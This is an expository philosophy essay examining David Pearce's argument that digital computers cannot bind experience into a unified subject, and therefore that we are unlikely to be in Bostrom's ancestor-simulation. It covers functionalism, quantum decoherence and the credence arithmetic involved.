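# David Pearce's phenomenal-binding objection to the simulation argument

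## What does the simulation argument assume about consciousness?

In *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, Nick Bostrom (2003) set out the simulation argument. He concluded that either civilisations like ours almost never reach an advanced stage of technology, or those that do almost never simulate their own past, or we are almost certainly living in such a simulation. Most of his reasoning is arithmetic, but it assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. The British philosopher David Pearce denies this. He holds that a digital computer cannot unite scattered bits of experience into one subject, so a being with unified experience is not a digital simulation.

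Pearce is best known for *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a 1995 manifesto calling for biotechnology to abolish suffering in humans and other animals. He told Clifford Sosis (2022), in *David Pearce on What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher*, that Bostrom, then a young postgraduate, read it and emailed him some objections. According to *A history of transhumanist thought*, the two founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, for people who want to extend human capacities through technology. Pearce rejects the simulation argument, but in HedWeb's *Objections*, a page of replies to critics on his website, he called it perhaps "the first interesting argument for the existence of a Creator in 2000 years". Bostrom quotes the line on his site, *The Simulation Argument*, and calls it an "exaggerated compliment".

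### Three claims and a fraction

The argument concerns technologically mature civilisations, which Bostrom calls "posthuman". They have most of the technology that physical law and their supplies of matter and energy allow, and could turn planets into computers. Bostrom estimates that a human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, and that simulating every mental life in human history would take very roughly 10^33 to 10^36 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second. Even at the high estimate, it could simulate all those mental lives in about a millionth of a second.

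Bostrom uses the term "ancestor-simulation" for a computer simulation of a civilisation's past that is detailed enough to include the minds of the people in it. Nearly all the computing power would go to simulating their brains, because the simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and model distant stars only roughly, as long as the people inside noticed nothing odd.

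If mature civilisations could run ancestor-simulations in vast numbers, Bostrom argues, at least one of these claims is true:

1. Almost all civilisations at our level end before they reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisations run ancestor-simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

To get there he works out f_sim, the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations:

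f_sim = f_P·N / (f_P·N + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach maturity, and N is the average number of ancestor-simulations that a mature civilisation runs. The 1 stands for each civilisation's original, unsimulated history. The full formula also contains H, the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it matures. In *Online Appendices for Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers spells out the reasoning that Bostrom left implicit, which is that an average civilisation accounts for H unsimulated people and f_P·N·H simulated ones. H multiplies every term, so it cancels.

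Suppose that 1% of civilisations mature and that each of these runs 1,000 ancestor-simulations on average. A hundred civilisations then produce a hundred original histories and, from the one that matures, a thousand simulated ones, so there are ten simulated people for every unsimulated person. In the formula, f_P·N is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and f_sim is 10/11, or about 91%.

Mature civilisations could average 1,000 ancestor-simulations each even if few of them ran any. Bostrom splits N into the fraction of mature civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, f_I, and the average number that those civilisations run, N_I. If one civilisation in a thousand were interested and ran a million simulations, the average would still be 1,000. Bostrom takes N_I to be enormous, since a single planet-sized computer could run a million simulations in about a second. If N_I were a billion,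 the product of f_P and f_I would have to be as low as one in a billion to bring f_sim down to a half. So either f_P or f_I is close to zero, or f_sim is close to one.

Chalmers points out that the simulation argument's count omits unsimulated robots with experiences like ours, and biological people who continue to have such experiences after their civilisation matures. Simulated people would have to outnumber these as well. *A patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) reported a bug in the original argument and proposed two repairs, either of which keeps the conclusion.

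A person can accept all this and still doubt that we are in a simulation, because the simulation argument presents that claim, called the simulation hypothesis, as only one of three possibilities. In the journal version of *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, Bostrom recommended dividing one's credence, or degree of belief, roughly evenly among the three. More recently, in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he gave the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declined to name a figure.

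### From the fraction to a belief about oneself

A fraction of 10/11 describes a population. It takes a further principle to turn it into a belief about one's own case, and Birch, in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, notes that Bostrom's case for that principle is independent of his case for the three claims. Bostrom calls it the bland indifference principle:

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

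If a person knew that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences live in simulations, and knew nothing to suggest which group she belonged to, her credence (Cr) in the hypothesis that she is in a simulation (SIM) should be x. In the worked case, it should be 10/11.

Bostrom compares this with a genetic sequence that some percentage of the population carries in its "junk" DNA, with no noticeable effect. Someone who has not been tested should set her credence that she carries it at that percentage, however much her mind and her life differ from those of the carriers. He adds that if almost everyone lives in a simulation and everyone bets on living in one, almost everyone wins.

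Some philosophers reject indifference principles of this kind. Chalmers describes a thought experiment by Adam Elga in which Dr Evil is about to press a button that will destroy the Earth. The planet's defenders make ten exact duplicates of him, with the same experiences, and tell him that any duplicate who presses the button will be tortured. By indifference, Dr Evil should think he is ten times more likely to be a duplicate than the original, so he should not press it. Many philosophers reply that the original has reason to believe he is the original. Chalmers leans towards indifference but thinks a modest form of it is enough for the simulation argument. On this form, a person should be indifferent among the beings with experiences like hers unless she has a special reason to favour one group.

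Bostrom's indifference principle applies only if we cannot tell from our experience whether we are simulated. Pearce thinks we can, because our experience is unified.

### Substrate-independence

The argument so far assumes that simulated people have experiences. Bostrom states this assumption explicitly and calls it substrate-independence. Mental states, he writes, can "supervene on any of a broad class of physical substrates". A substrate is the material a mind depends on, and mental states supervene on it if they cannot differ unless something in it differs. Brains are made of carbon-based cells, but on this view "silicon-based processors inside a computer could in principle do the trick as well". Bostrom grants that the assumption is "not entirely uncontroversial" but takes it as given, referring to arguments that others have made instead of defending it himself.

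Bostrom tries to assume only a weak form of substrate-independence. He assumes that experience would arise if a computer reproduced the structure of a human brain's computations in fine enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses (the junctions between nerve cells). His argument requires only that a computer running a suitable program would in fact be conscious, not that this holds in every possible world or follows from the meaning of "conscious". He also doesn't assume that behaving like a human being in every situation would be enough to give a program a mind, so his argument is compatible with a machine that passes any test of conversation but feels nothing.

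Brain chemicals such as neurotransmitters and growth factors plainly affect how people think and learn, but Bostrom assumes that they affect what people feel only through their influence on the brain's computations. If two brains could never differ in experience without also differing in which synapses discharge, a simulation at the level of synapses would capture everything that matters to experience.

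These concessions do not answer a critic who thinks that experience depends on a physical feature of the brain that its computations leave out. Adding detail to the simulation does not help either, because it only adds more computation. Pearce is such a critic, and so is Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025), who argues in *Simulation Scenarios* that some of the reasons people give for the assumption, probably including the main ones, are bad. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, reports Godfrey-Smith's suggestion that felt experience may depend on electrical oscillations in living nerve cells, which a simulation would represent but not have.

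The argument needs the assumption when Bostrom counts people. The fraction f_sim covers people with human-type experiences, and under the indifference principle a person divides her credence among the people she might be. Someone who is having an experience cannot be a simulated figure that has none, no matter how many such figures exist. Similarly, a customer in a shop with ten mannequins for every customer should not conclude that she is probably a mannequin. Bostrom also leaves such figures out of his count of simulated persons when he discusses simulations that need less computing power because they fully simulate only one person or a small group. He calls everyone else in these simulations "shadow-people", simulated just well enough that the fully simulated people suspect nothing.

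Anyone who denies that simulated people could be conscious therefore rejects a premise of the argument, and the formula doesn't apply. Chalmers uses the term "sim blocker" for anything that would prevent simulated people from outnumbering unsimulated people. He finds it arbitrary to count extinction and lack of interest among the possible conclusions while ruling out "Conscious sims are impossible" by assumption. In his own version, we should be highly confident that either we are simulated, or humanlike simulated beings are impossible, or they are possible but few unsimulated beings will make them. This includes Pearce's view as one of the options. Chalmers's version seems fairer, since the premise that simulated people could be conscious is at least as open to dispute as any forecast about what advanced civilisations will want.

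Pearce points out that the simulation argument also requires simulated people to have experiences like ours. If theirs differed recognisably, we could tell which group we belonged to. On HedWeb he says that the argument therefore needs a principle that qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the look of red or the sting of a burn, stay the same from one substrate to another, and that its supporters have to take this "on faith". He suggests that even a conscious computer might have an inner life as different from ours as dreaming is from waking. Bostrom assumes that experience depends on computation alone and that the computations would be the same. This covers Pearce's point, but the assumption has to hold for the character of experience as well as its existence.

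### Functionalism

The usual support for the assumption is functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal role, meaning its causes, its interactions with other mental states, and the behaviour it leads to. On this account, pain is whatever state typically results from injury, makes a creature want the state to stop, and causes it to wince and pull away. A silicon system could therefore be in pain if one of its states played that role. The view also implies that a computer with the same organisation as a whole brain would have the same mind.

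Some writers list functionalism as the argument's first premise, as *A Problem for the Simulation Hypothesis* does, but Bostrom needs only the weaker claim that the right computations are accompanied by experience. A dualist, who thinks that experience is something over and above the physical world, could accept this claim by holding that a law of nature ties experience to those computations. In practice, most of the confidence in the claim comes from functionalism.

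Pearce gave a fair account of the reasoning behind this assumption when he spoke to Magnus Vinding in *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience* (2021). Believers reason that a digital computer could perform any well-defined mental task that a human can, and that the same program can run on a machine made of silicon, carbon or gallium oxide. They add that a computer could in principle reproduce the behaviour of a whole brain, and that our minds must be identical with states of our brains, since otherwise dualism would be true. Insisting that only living tissue can be conscious then looks like prejudice, or "carbon chauvinism". Pearce added that most believers would admit this is not a rigorous argument, and he is right that it isn't. Its steps concern what a computer could do, but the dispute is about whether experience would accompany it. Chalmers, who favours functionalism, accepts that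 biological views of consciousness are serious possibilities.

### Phenomenal binding

Pearce's objection to functionalism rests on phenomenal binding, the joining of separately processed features into single experienced objects, and of those objects into one experienced scene. For example, a spectator at a football match can see 22 players at once, each in a coloured shirt and moving in a certain direction. Different groups of cells in her brain respond to colour, edges and motion, but she sees whole players together on one pitch.

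Binding has to combine the right features. Jonathan Cohen, in *Multimodal binding as mereological co-constituency*, uses the example of a green triangle beside a red square. A visual system that registered only green, red, triangle and square could not tell this display from a red triangle beside a green square, but people can tell them apart at a glance.

Brain damage can disrupt binding. People with simultanagnosia cannot see more than one object at a time. Coslett and Lie (2008), in *Simultanagnosia*, described a patient, K.E., who had difficulty even with single objects. He could read a word aloud but could not name the colour of its ink. In experiments, features he could not report still influenced his performance, so his brain had evidently processed them without making them part of an object he could describe. This does not prove that the colour was missing from his experience, because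 his reports are only an indirect guide to what he experienced. It does suggest that a brain can process and use a feature without binding it to the object's other features.

The same gap could in principle exist in a machine. A computer linked to cameras might track all 22 players and predict their next moves without having any single point of view from which it experienced the match. Most functionalists would expect a computer that reproduced the spectator's whole brain to have such a point of view, because they think that reproducing the organisation of her brain would also reproduce the unity of her experience. Pearce holds that the computer would have no such point of view, however closely its program copied her brain.

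## Why does Pearce think a digital computer cannot be a unified subject?

Pearce starts from two assumptions, which he set out in his 2021 interview with Vinding. The first is that people never perceive their surroundings directly. The brain builds a model of them, which he calls a world-simulation, and everything a person sees, hears or touches belongs to that model. (This is not a simulation in Bostrom's sense, because the person's own brain runs it.) On this view, when the spectator at the football match sees 22 players on a pitch, the players she experiences are in her head. The unity of the scene is therefore a fact about her brain, and a theory of the brain has to explain it.

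The other assumption is physicalism, the view that only the physical is real and that physics could in principle describe everything that happens. Pearce takes this to rule out strong emergence, in which a whole has properties that could not be derived, even in principle, from its parts and their laws. He says strong emergence would be "akin to magic". He accepts weak emergence, of which life is an example. Biologists find it convenient to say that DNA copies itself, but physics and chemistry account for every step.

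Unlike most physicalists, Pearce does not assume that the basic ingredients of the world lack experience. His working view, non-materialist physicalism, is that physics describes the world completely and that the things its equations describe are, in themselves, experience. He takes the reasoning from the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Arthur Eddington, who argued that physics tells us how things behave and relate to each other, but not what they are like in themselves. A person knows only one piece of the physical world from the inside, her own brain, and there she finds experience. Pearce supposes that the rest of the world is the same kind of thing. This generalises from a single, very unusual sample, though he can fairly reply that nobody has evidence for the opposite.

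On this view, minds are rare because binding is rare. A hydrogen atom in deep space may involve some faint experience, but it is not a mind.

### Pixels of experience

A digital computer stores everything as bits, each a 1 or a 0. Physically, a bit might be a high or low voltage, and most people assume that a voltage feels nothing. Pearce says that if they are right, the computer feels nothing either.

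Pearce then grants, for the sake of argument, that each bit has its own experience, a tiny "pixel" separate from all the others. Every 1 might be a speck of red and every 0 a speck of blue. The program would still run exactly as before, because it depends only on which bits are 1s and which are 0s. The machine would contain billions of experiences, but Pearce sees nothing in the running of the program that would join them. He calls such a machine a micro-experiential zombie, meaning a system whose smallest parts may have experiences but which has none as a whole.

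A faster processor would change the specks more often, and a more complex program would change them in more intricate patterns, but each speck would stay separate. The computer relies on this separation, because if neighbouring bits blended into each other, they would lose the definite values that the program works on.

Pearce draws the same conclusion about artificial neural networks, in which many simple units pass signals to each other and training adjusts the strength of their connections. Even if each unit had its own flicker of experience, and all the units that respond to one object became active at the same moment, he thinks there would be many separate flickers but no experience of the whole object. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview with William Joy for the thirtieth anniversary of the manifesto, he applied the argument to large language models and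 to whole-brain emulations, which are programs that reproduce the workings of an entire brain. An ancestor-simulation would consist largely of such emulations. Pearce thinks a classical computer built from carbon would fail in the same way as one built from silicon.

The two interviews together give this argument:

1. A human being has unified experience.
2. Whatever is true of a whole must follow from its physical parts and their laws.
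3. A digital computer works on bits that stay separate, whatever program it runs.
4. Separate bits do not add up to a unified experience, whether or not each has an experience of its own.
5. So a digital computer cannot have unified experience, even if its program copies a human brain.

This argument does not involve quantum theory. Most of the dispute is about the claim that separate bits cannot add up to a unified experience. The pixel thought experiment illustrates this claim but does not prove it. A functionalist will say that the right program joins the pixels, just as the right chemistry makes a living cell.

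In *Non-Materialist Physicalism* (2014, revised 2016), Pearce replies with the example of a video game character. The character looks like a whole person, although the screen contains only separate points of light. The player's mind joins them, and nothing inside the machine corresponds to this joining. This is right about video games, but a game character has nothing like the internal organisation of a brain, so the example does not settle what would happen in an emulation. Pearce also grants Vinding that digital minds could exist if abstract patterns of computation could create experience, but he thinks physicalism rules this out.

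### From a unified mind to a unified physical state

Vinding summarised Pearce's reasoning in four steps:

1. We observe that our minds are unified.
2. Physicalism is true, so a mind is identical with something physical.
3. A unified mind must therefore be a unified physical state.
4. Only quantum-coherent states are unified in the required sense.

Pearce replied, "1 to 4, yes!" Quantum theory enters only at the last step. The earlier steps rest on what experience is like and on the identity of mind and brain. Vinding reasons that if "mind" and "brain state" are two descriptions of one thing, the unity that appears in one description must appear in the other. His example is a computer made of lighthouses that exchange signals across hundreds of kilometres. It is hard to say where in such a system a single mind would be, unless the mind is something beyond the physical system.

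Vinding adds that a person could accept the first three steps, stay undecided about quantum coherence, and still think it very unlikely that today's digital computers have unified minds. This is a sensible fallback because it doesn't depend on Pearce's most speculative claim. But anyone who takes it must still explain what makes a physical state unified and why no state of a computer qualifies.

### Why ordinary neurons would fail too

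The same reasoning raises a problem for brains. Textbooks describe the human brain as having about 86 billion neurons, each with its own membrane, separated at chemical synapses by gaps of 20 to 40 nanometres. If each neuron had its own tiny experience, the brain would seem to contain 86 billion separate experiences but no unified mind. Pearce calls this "mind-dust", a phrase he borrows from the psychologist William James.

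Many neuroscientists have suggested that the brain binds features by synchrony, so that the cells responding to a cat's colour, outline and movement fire in step. Pearce accepts that these cells fire in step, but he thinks synchrony only restates the problem. If a million people each felt a pinprick at the same instant, no giant mind would feel agony. He thinks a brain in dreamless sleep is just a collection of separate cells.

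When we are awake, our experience is unified. Pearce concludes that the textbook picture of the neuron is incomplete, because he thinks we would otherwise have to accept strong emergence or dualism. So he looks for a state that physics describes as a single thing, and he finds it in quantum superposition.

A quantum system can be in a superposition, which is a combination of alternative states. For example, the spin of an electron can be up, down, or a superposition of the two. This differs from a spin that is either up or down but unknown, because the alternatives in a superposition can interfere, like overlapping waves, and produce results that neither would produce alone. They interfere only while the superposition is coherent, meaning that the waves keep a fixed relation to each other. Pearce stresses that a superposition is a single state, not a collection of smaller ones.

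He calls his proposal "Schrödinger's neurons", after the thought experiment in which quantum theory seems to imply that a cat is both alive and dead. He suggests that when a person sees a cat, the neurons that handle its colour, edges and movement are in a coherent superposition, and that this single state is her experience of the cat. Pearce says that she still sees an ordinary cat, and that only the physical state that carries the experience is quantum.

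That distinction weakens his case. If a quantum state can carry the experience of an ordinary-looking cat, then an experience need not resemble its carrier in every way. Pearce needs to explain why a unified experience must still have a unified carrier.

It is also unclear whether superposition could explain binding. A superposition combines alternatives, such as a neuron firing and the same neuron resting, but seeing a black cat run requires combining features that are all present together. Entanglement, in which several particles share a state that cannot be split into one state for each, seems closer to what Pearce needs. But he grants that entanglement is everywhere in nature, so entanglement alone would not distinguish minds from other things.

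Pearce has not ruled out the alternatives either. Vinding asked him why synchronised electromagnetic fields in the brain would not be enough. Pearce replied that the strength and phase of the field vary at random in light from an incoherent source, but this does not address synchronised fields. His own criterion also has odd results. In *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, he accepts that superfluid helium, a liquid in which huge numbers of atoms share one quantum state, would count as a unified subject.

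### The decoherence objection

When a system in a superposition interacts with its surroundings, the relations between the parts of the superposition spread into the surroundings, and the system starts to behave like an ordinary object. Physicists call this decoherence, and it happens very fast in anything warm and wet.

The physicist Max Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how fast it would happen in a neuron. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron in a superposition of firing and resting would therefore have about a million ions in a superposition of being inside and outside. A collision between any one of these ions and a neighbouring particle is enough to give away where the ions are. If each ion collides Λ times per second and N ions are involved, the superposition lasts for about

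τ ≈ 1 / (N·Λ)

Tegmark's estimate is about 10^-14 seconds for a single ion and a million times shorter, or 10^-20 seconds, for a million ions. He estimated 10^-13 seconds for microtubules, the protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. He considered them because the physicist Roger Penrose had proposed them as the site of quantum computation in the brain.

Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second. A superposition of a neuron firing and resting would decohere at least 10^18 times faster. Tegmark adds that a better-protected quantum system somewhere in the brain would not help, because it would decohere as soon as it communicated with the neurons. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a review by sceptical physicists, accepts his estimates.

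Defenders of Penrose's theory have disputed the microtubule figure. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński corrected what they saw as errors in Tegmark's model and calculated 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, with longer times possible under special conditions. But they agree with Tegmark that superpositions of neurons firing and not firing are unlikely, and say that no contemporary quantum model relies on them. Pearce's proposal concerns whole neurons spread across the brain, so their defence gives it little support.

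Pearce accepts the numbers. He told Vinding that superpositions of neurons would last femtoseconds or less (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), while our mental life unfolds over tens or hundreds of milliseconds. But he thinks it is a mistake to conclude that such brief states cannot matter.

Pearce's main reply comes from non-materialist physicalism. If experience is what physical states are in themselves, then even the briefest superposition feels like something. He compares waking life to a film running at between 10^13 and 10^20 frames per second, where each frame is a complete and unified state. We don't notice the gaps, just as a cinema audience doesn't notice them at 24 frames per second.

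A cinema audience sees movement because each viewer's brain combines the frames, but Pearce acknowledges that he cannot appeal to a further viewer inside the head. If separate neurons cannot add up to one experience, it is hard to see how separate frames could. An earlier abstract, *Quantum computing* (Pearce, 2010), avoids having to join the frames by proposing that a single frame can contain hundreds of milliseconds of experienced time. However, Pearce does not explain how a state that lasts less than a femtosecond comes to have such content.

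At best, then, this reply shows that the brain contains brief flashes of unified experience, but not that they are experiences of cats or football matches. By the same reasoning, the electrons in a computer chip would have their own brief superpositions, which Pearce dismisses as noise. He therefore needs some process that makes the superpositions in a brain orderly.

Pearce draws on "quantum Darwinism", physicist Wojciech Zurek's theory of how the everyday world arises from the quantum one. A physical system is constantly disturbed by its surroundings. Some of its states survive and leave many copies of information about themselves in the surroundings, while others disappear. Pearce proposes that a similar selection takes place among superpositions in the brain, and that those that track useful features of the world, such as an approaching lion, survive slightly better than random ones.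 He told Vinding that more of this selection happens in every second of our lives than natural selection has achieved in four billion years.

Even if the selection is intense, it seems to favour the wrong states. Tegmark notes that decoherence normally favours states in which things have definite positions and rapidly destroys superpositions of those states. This leaves ordinary neurons that are either firing or resting. Pearce needs the superpositions to survive, or at least to be shaped by selection before they vanish. Ordinary natural selection would not obviously help either. It can favour a brain state only if the state affects what an animal does, and even the firing of one neuron takes about 10^16 times as long as Tegmark estimates the superposition lasts. Pearce has no worked-out mechanism that answers these problems. He told Vinding that he would love to read a paper on quantum Darwinism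 in the nervous system but was not capable of writing it.

### The proposed experiment

Pearce would prefer to settle the question by experiment. Physicists detect superpositions with an interferometer, which splits a wave and recombines it. If a particle has travelled as a wave along several paths at once, it produces a pattern of stripes that no single path could produce.

Pearce proposes to grow a network of living neurons in a dish and train it to recognise various objects. Researchers would present one object and use ordinary methods to find out which neurons fire together. They would then use a far more advanced form of interferometry to look for superpositions on timescales below a femtosecond, and compare the neurons in any superpositions they found with the ones that had fired.

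His conjecture predicts a perfect match. It would fail if there were no interference, because that would mean superpositions do not occur in such networks. It would also fail if the interference involved the wrong neurons. For example, if the network recognised a chair but the superposition involved cells that respond to a hippopotamus, the superposition would be mere noise. Pearce says either result would also refute his attempt to save physicalism. A match would be astonishing, but inferring a unified experience from coherence in those neurons would still require an argument.

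Nobody appears to have run the experiment as of 2026, and the technology is far from ready. *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues, 2025) reports interference with clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms, which the University of Vienna's *Record in Quantum Macroscopicity* lists as the most massive particles to have shown it. The clusters were about 8 nanometres across, came from a source cooled to 77 kelvin (about −196 °C) and flew through an ultra-high vacuum. The researchers write that interference with large biological particles still requires significant advances.

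A neuron contains trillions of atoms, and a working network has to stay warm and wet. Pearce also needs to detect a different kind of superposition. The Vienna group put the position of a whole cluster into superposition as it flew through gratings made of light, but Pearce needs to detect superpositions of activity in stationary cells. He has not explained how an interferometer would do that. In *David Pearce on the "Schrodinger's Neurons Conjecture"* (2016), he admitted that he sometimes doubted the experiment would ever happen. Gómez Emilsson (2026) writes in *Pearce in Tepoztlán*, a report of a talk that May, that Pearce had made no progress on it.

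Pearce told Vinding that the proposal was "only a conjecture, not an affirmation of belief". In an online Q&A collection, Pearce (2015) called non-materialist physicalism "utterly crazy and probably false – but worth falsifying". According to Gómez Emilsson, he now gives it a probability of about 50%.

Pearce is often much firmer about computers. He told Joy that no classical machine could support binding. But in his slides for a Berkeley conference on machine consciousness, *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology* (Pearce, 2026), he advised his audience to believe his claims about digital zombies only if the experiment proves him right. That is more cautious than Vinding's fallback, under which a person could doubt digital minds without any result about quantum states in neurons.

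## Does unified experience show that we are not simulated?

Pearce's longest discussion of Bostrom is a reply to an objection to *The Hedonistic Imperative*. According to Objection 35 on HedWeb, if we probably live in an ancestor-simulation, our descendants will not abolish suffering, because they will have created a world full of it. Pearce answers that more compassionate descendants would not choose to recreate such misery, but he first asks whether anyone could live in an ancestor-simulation at all.

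Pearce says there is no evidence for substrate-independence. Computers can already beat the best human chess players "without any hint of consciousness", and he sees no reason why doing more tasks well would make them conscious. He is also puzzled by nested simulations, in which simulated people build computers and run simulations of their own. If experiences arose at every level, but the circuits of the bottom machine already accounted for everything that happened, the experiences would have no effects, and it would be hard to explain why simulated people talked about them. This is a fair puzzle, but someone could ask the same about experiences, neurons and the atoms that make up neurons.

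In the reply, Pearce merely supposes that only quantum-coherent states in the brain can explain unified experience. A conscious mind would then depend directly on the world's basic physical hardware, while a silicon computer would be a collection of separate specks of experience. This would undercut the statistical grounds for thinking that we probably live in an ancestor-simulation.

Pearce concedes that his doubts do not entail that minds need a particular material, since simulators might copy fine details of carbon chemistry that a coarser simulation would miss. He expects most scientists to be unwilling to accept his view of matter. He also grants that "none of the above reasoning is decisive", because nobody understands consciousness. He concludes that all three of Bostrom's claims may be false. He thinks that perhaps intelligent life survives and some of our descendants run ancestor-simulations,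 but that we are very unlikely to be in one. This is consistent, because Bostrom derives his three claims only after assuming that simulated people would be conscious.

### An unsupported premise or a refutation?

Pearce does not appear to have published a single argument that runs from the unity of our experience to the conclusion that we are not simulated. It has to be assembled from several texts. Objection 35 connects unified minds with the world's hardware, and the premise that classical computers are "incapable of phenomenal binding" comes from his conversation with Vinding. Put together, the argument is:

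1. I am a bound subject, meaning a being whose experiences are joined in one point of view.
2. No classical computer can produce a bound subject, whatever program it runs.
3. Everyone in an ancestor-simulation of the kind Bostrom describes is part of a program on a classical computer.
4. So I am not in such a simulation.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and few people would deny that their experience is unified. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends mostly on the premise about classical computers.

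A critic can use that premise to support a modest claim or an ambitious one. The modest claim is that Bostrom has not given us a reason to think we are simulated, because nobody has shown that computers could be conscious. This leaves the simulation hypothesis as likely as it was before he wrote. The ambitious claim is that the hypothesis is false, which would require computers to be incapable of unified experience. The LessWrong post *We are not living in a simulation* tries to challenge Bostrom by attacking substrate-independence, but its title would follow only if that assumption were false, not just unproven. Objection 35 makes a reasonable case for the modest claim but supports the ambitious one only with the supposition about quantum states.

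Pearce has to argue from the unity of experience, rather than from its existence alone, because on his working view everything physical consists of experience, including computer chips. Someone who thinks that silicon feels nothing could argue directly from "I have experiences" to "I am not a computer program", without appealing to unity. In a post on HedWeb (2026), Pearce distinguishes the conjecture that the Sun is consciousness from the conjecture that the Sun is conscious. A computer running an ancestor-simulation might likewise consist of experience without being a subject, so the existence of experience would not show whether a world is simulated.

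Anyone who can wonder whether she is one of the computer's isolated specks of experience, such as a speck of red, is not one. Following even a short sentence requires holding several words in mind together, and that takes some unity.

### What a bound subject should believe

Suppose there are ten simulated people for every unsimulated one, and a person gives credence p to the claim that digital computers can support binding. If computers can't, the simulated people are unconscious figures that only behave like people. How confident should she be that she is simulated, given that she is a bound subject?

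It depends on what she might have been. Let p be 0.1, and picture ten equally likely worlds, each containing ten simulated figures and one unsimulated person. Digital binding works in only one of these worlds. Suppose first that she counts unconscious figures among the things she might have been. She then starts with 110 candidates, of which 100 are simulated, so her credence in being simulated is 10/11, or 0.91. When she takes into account that she is a bound subject, she can cross out the 90 unconscious figures. Ten simulated subjects and ten unsimulated ones remain, and her credence falls to 0.50. In general, it falls from 10/11 to

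10p / (10p + 1)

Her credence that digital binding works also rises, from 0.10 to 0.55, because 11 of the 20 remaining candidates live in the one world where it does. So the observation that makes her doubt that she is simulated should also make her doubt Pearce's premise.

Now suppose that she counts only bound subjects, and that she doesn't treat a world as more likely just because it contains more of them. The chance that digital binding works is 0.1, and if it does, 10 of the 11 subjects are simulated. Her credence in being simulated is therefore

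p × 10/11 = 10p/11

which is about 0.09. Her credence in digital binding stays at 0.10, because she was certain to find herself a bound subject whichever world she was in.

The gap between these answers grows with the number of simulations:

| Simulated people per unsimulated person | Credence in digital binding beforehand (p) | Credence in being simulated if unconscious figures count | Credence in being simulated if only bound subjects count |
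|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.99999 | 0.10 |

If there are a million simulated people for each unsimulated one, a person who counts unconscious figures remains almost certain that she is simulated. She also becomes almost certain that computers can support binding, even though she first thought it unlikely. Noticing that her experience is unified seems like far too little evidence for that conclusion about computers.

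There is a good case for leaving the unconscious figures out. Mitchell Porter, in a comment reprinted in Qualia Computing's *You are not a zombie*, calls finding oneself conscious "anthropically necessary". He means that if a universe contains both conscious beings and unconscious machines, a person could only have found herself among the conscious beings. Bostrom's indifference principle also covers only people with experiences. But a person who counts only bound subjects gets 0.50 again if she thinks that worlds with more of them are proportionally more likely. Philosophers disagree about whether to weight worlds this way.

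If worlds are not weighted, credence in being simulated can never exceed p, which makes Pearce's conclusion look strong. But unity is then not evidence against the simulation hypothesis, since every candidate has it. The low figure comes entirely from the person's prior confidence that computers cannot support binding. Someone who thinks they probably can will get a high figure from the same formula, however unified her experience is. Pearce himself admits on HedWeb that he may be "catastrophically wrong" about classical computers.

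### Simulators with quantum computers

Pearce considers the reply that the simulators might use classical computers to simulate a quantum brain. A classical computer can in principle calculate anything that a quantum computer can, though sometimes far more slowly. Bostrom's supporters could therefore say that if the brain is a quantum computer, a classical machine would still reproduce its workings.

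Pearce answers that this confuses what a system does with what it feels like. A classical machine might calculate every output of a quantum brain without having any of its felt qualities. This reply repeats the argument about separate bits, so it is only as strong as that argument. He adds that a computation lasting millennia would not feel like one lasting milliseconds. This is less convincing, because everything inside a slow simulation, including the clocks and the people's thoughts, would slow down together, so functionalists would expect the people to notice nothing.

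The computing power required is a better reason to doubt that we are simulated. In general, an exact classical description of n two-state quantum systems requires 2^n numbers. For 300 systems that is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If a simulation had to track large coherent states across a whole brain, Bostrom's estimates of computing power would no longer apply, and a mature civilisation might not be able to run vast numbers of ancestor-simulations on classical machines.

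A quantum computer could avoid that overhead. Its hardware would also have quantum-coherent states, which Pearce thinks give rise to unified experience. He admits that we might be "simulated quantum mind/brains" running on such a machine. Taken as a whole, his argument therefore rules out only simulations on classical computers.

Pearce could still appeal to the requirement that simulated experiences be like ours. If experience is what physical states are in themselves, a coherent state of superconducting circuits might feel nothing like a coherent state of neurons. That would fit his general view, but nobody knows which physical differences would change how a state feels.

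The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers a more extreme case in *On whether we're living in a simulation* (2024), his remarks for a panel with Chalmers. Penrose and his collaborator Stuart Hameroff believe consciousness depends on physical processes that no computer could calculate. Aaronson doesn't believe them, but he points out that even if they were right, a larger universe with the same uncomputable physics could simulate ours. Likewise, if binding needs unusual physics, the simulators may have that physics too.

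However, Aaronson also doubts the usual argument from numbers. A computer that fits inside our universe could presumably simulate only a smaller universe. So if we are simulated, our simulators live in a larger universe and are not our descendants. He grants that there are ways around this, such as simulating distant galaxies only in rough outline. But anyone who appeals to a larger universe with different hardware can no longer rely on estimates of what our descendants will build.

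If we are simulated, everything we know about silicon, neurons and quantum theory also comes from observations made inside the simulation. Those observations would be evidence about the simulated world, not about the computer that runs it. Pearce himself suggests that the laws of quantum mechanics might be an artefact of the simulation. That would weaken his quantum proposal more than his claim that separate parts cannot add up to one experience, which, if true, would apply to hardware in any universe. But we would have no way of knowing whether the simulators' hardware consists of separate parts.

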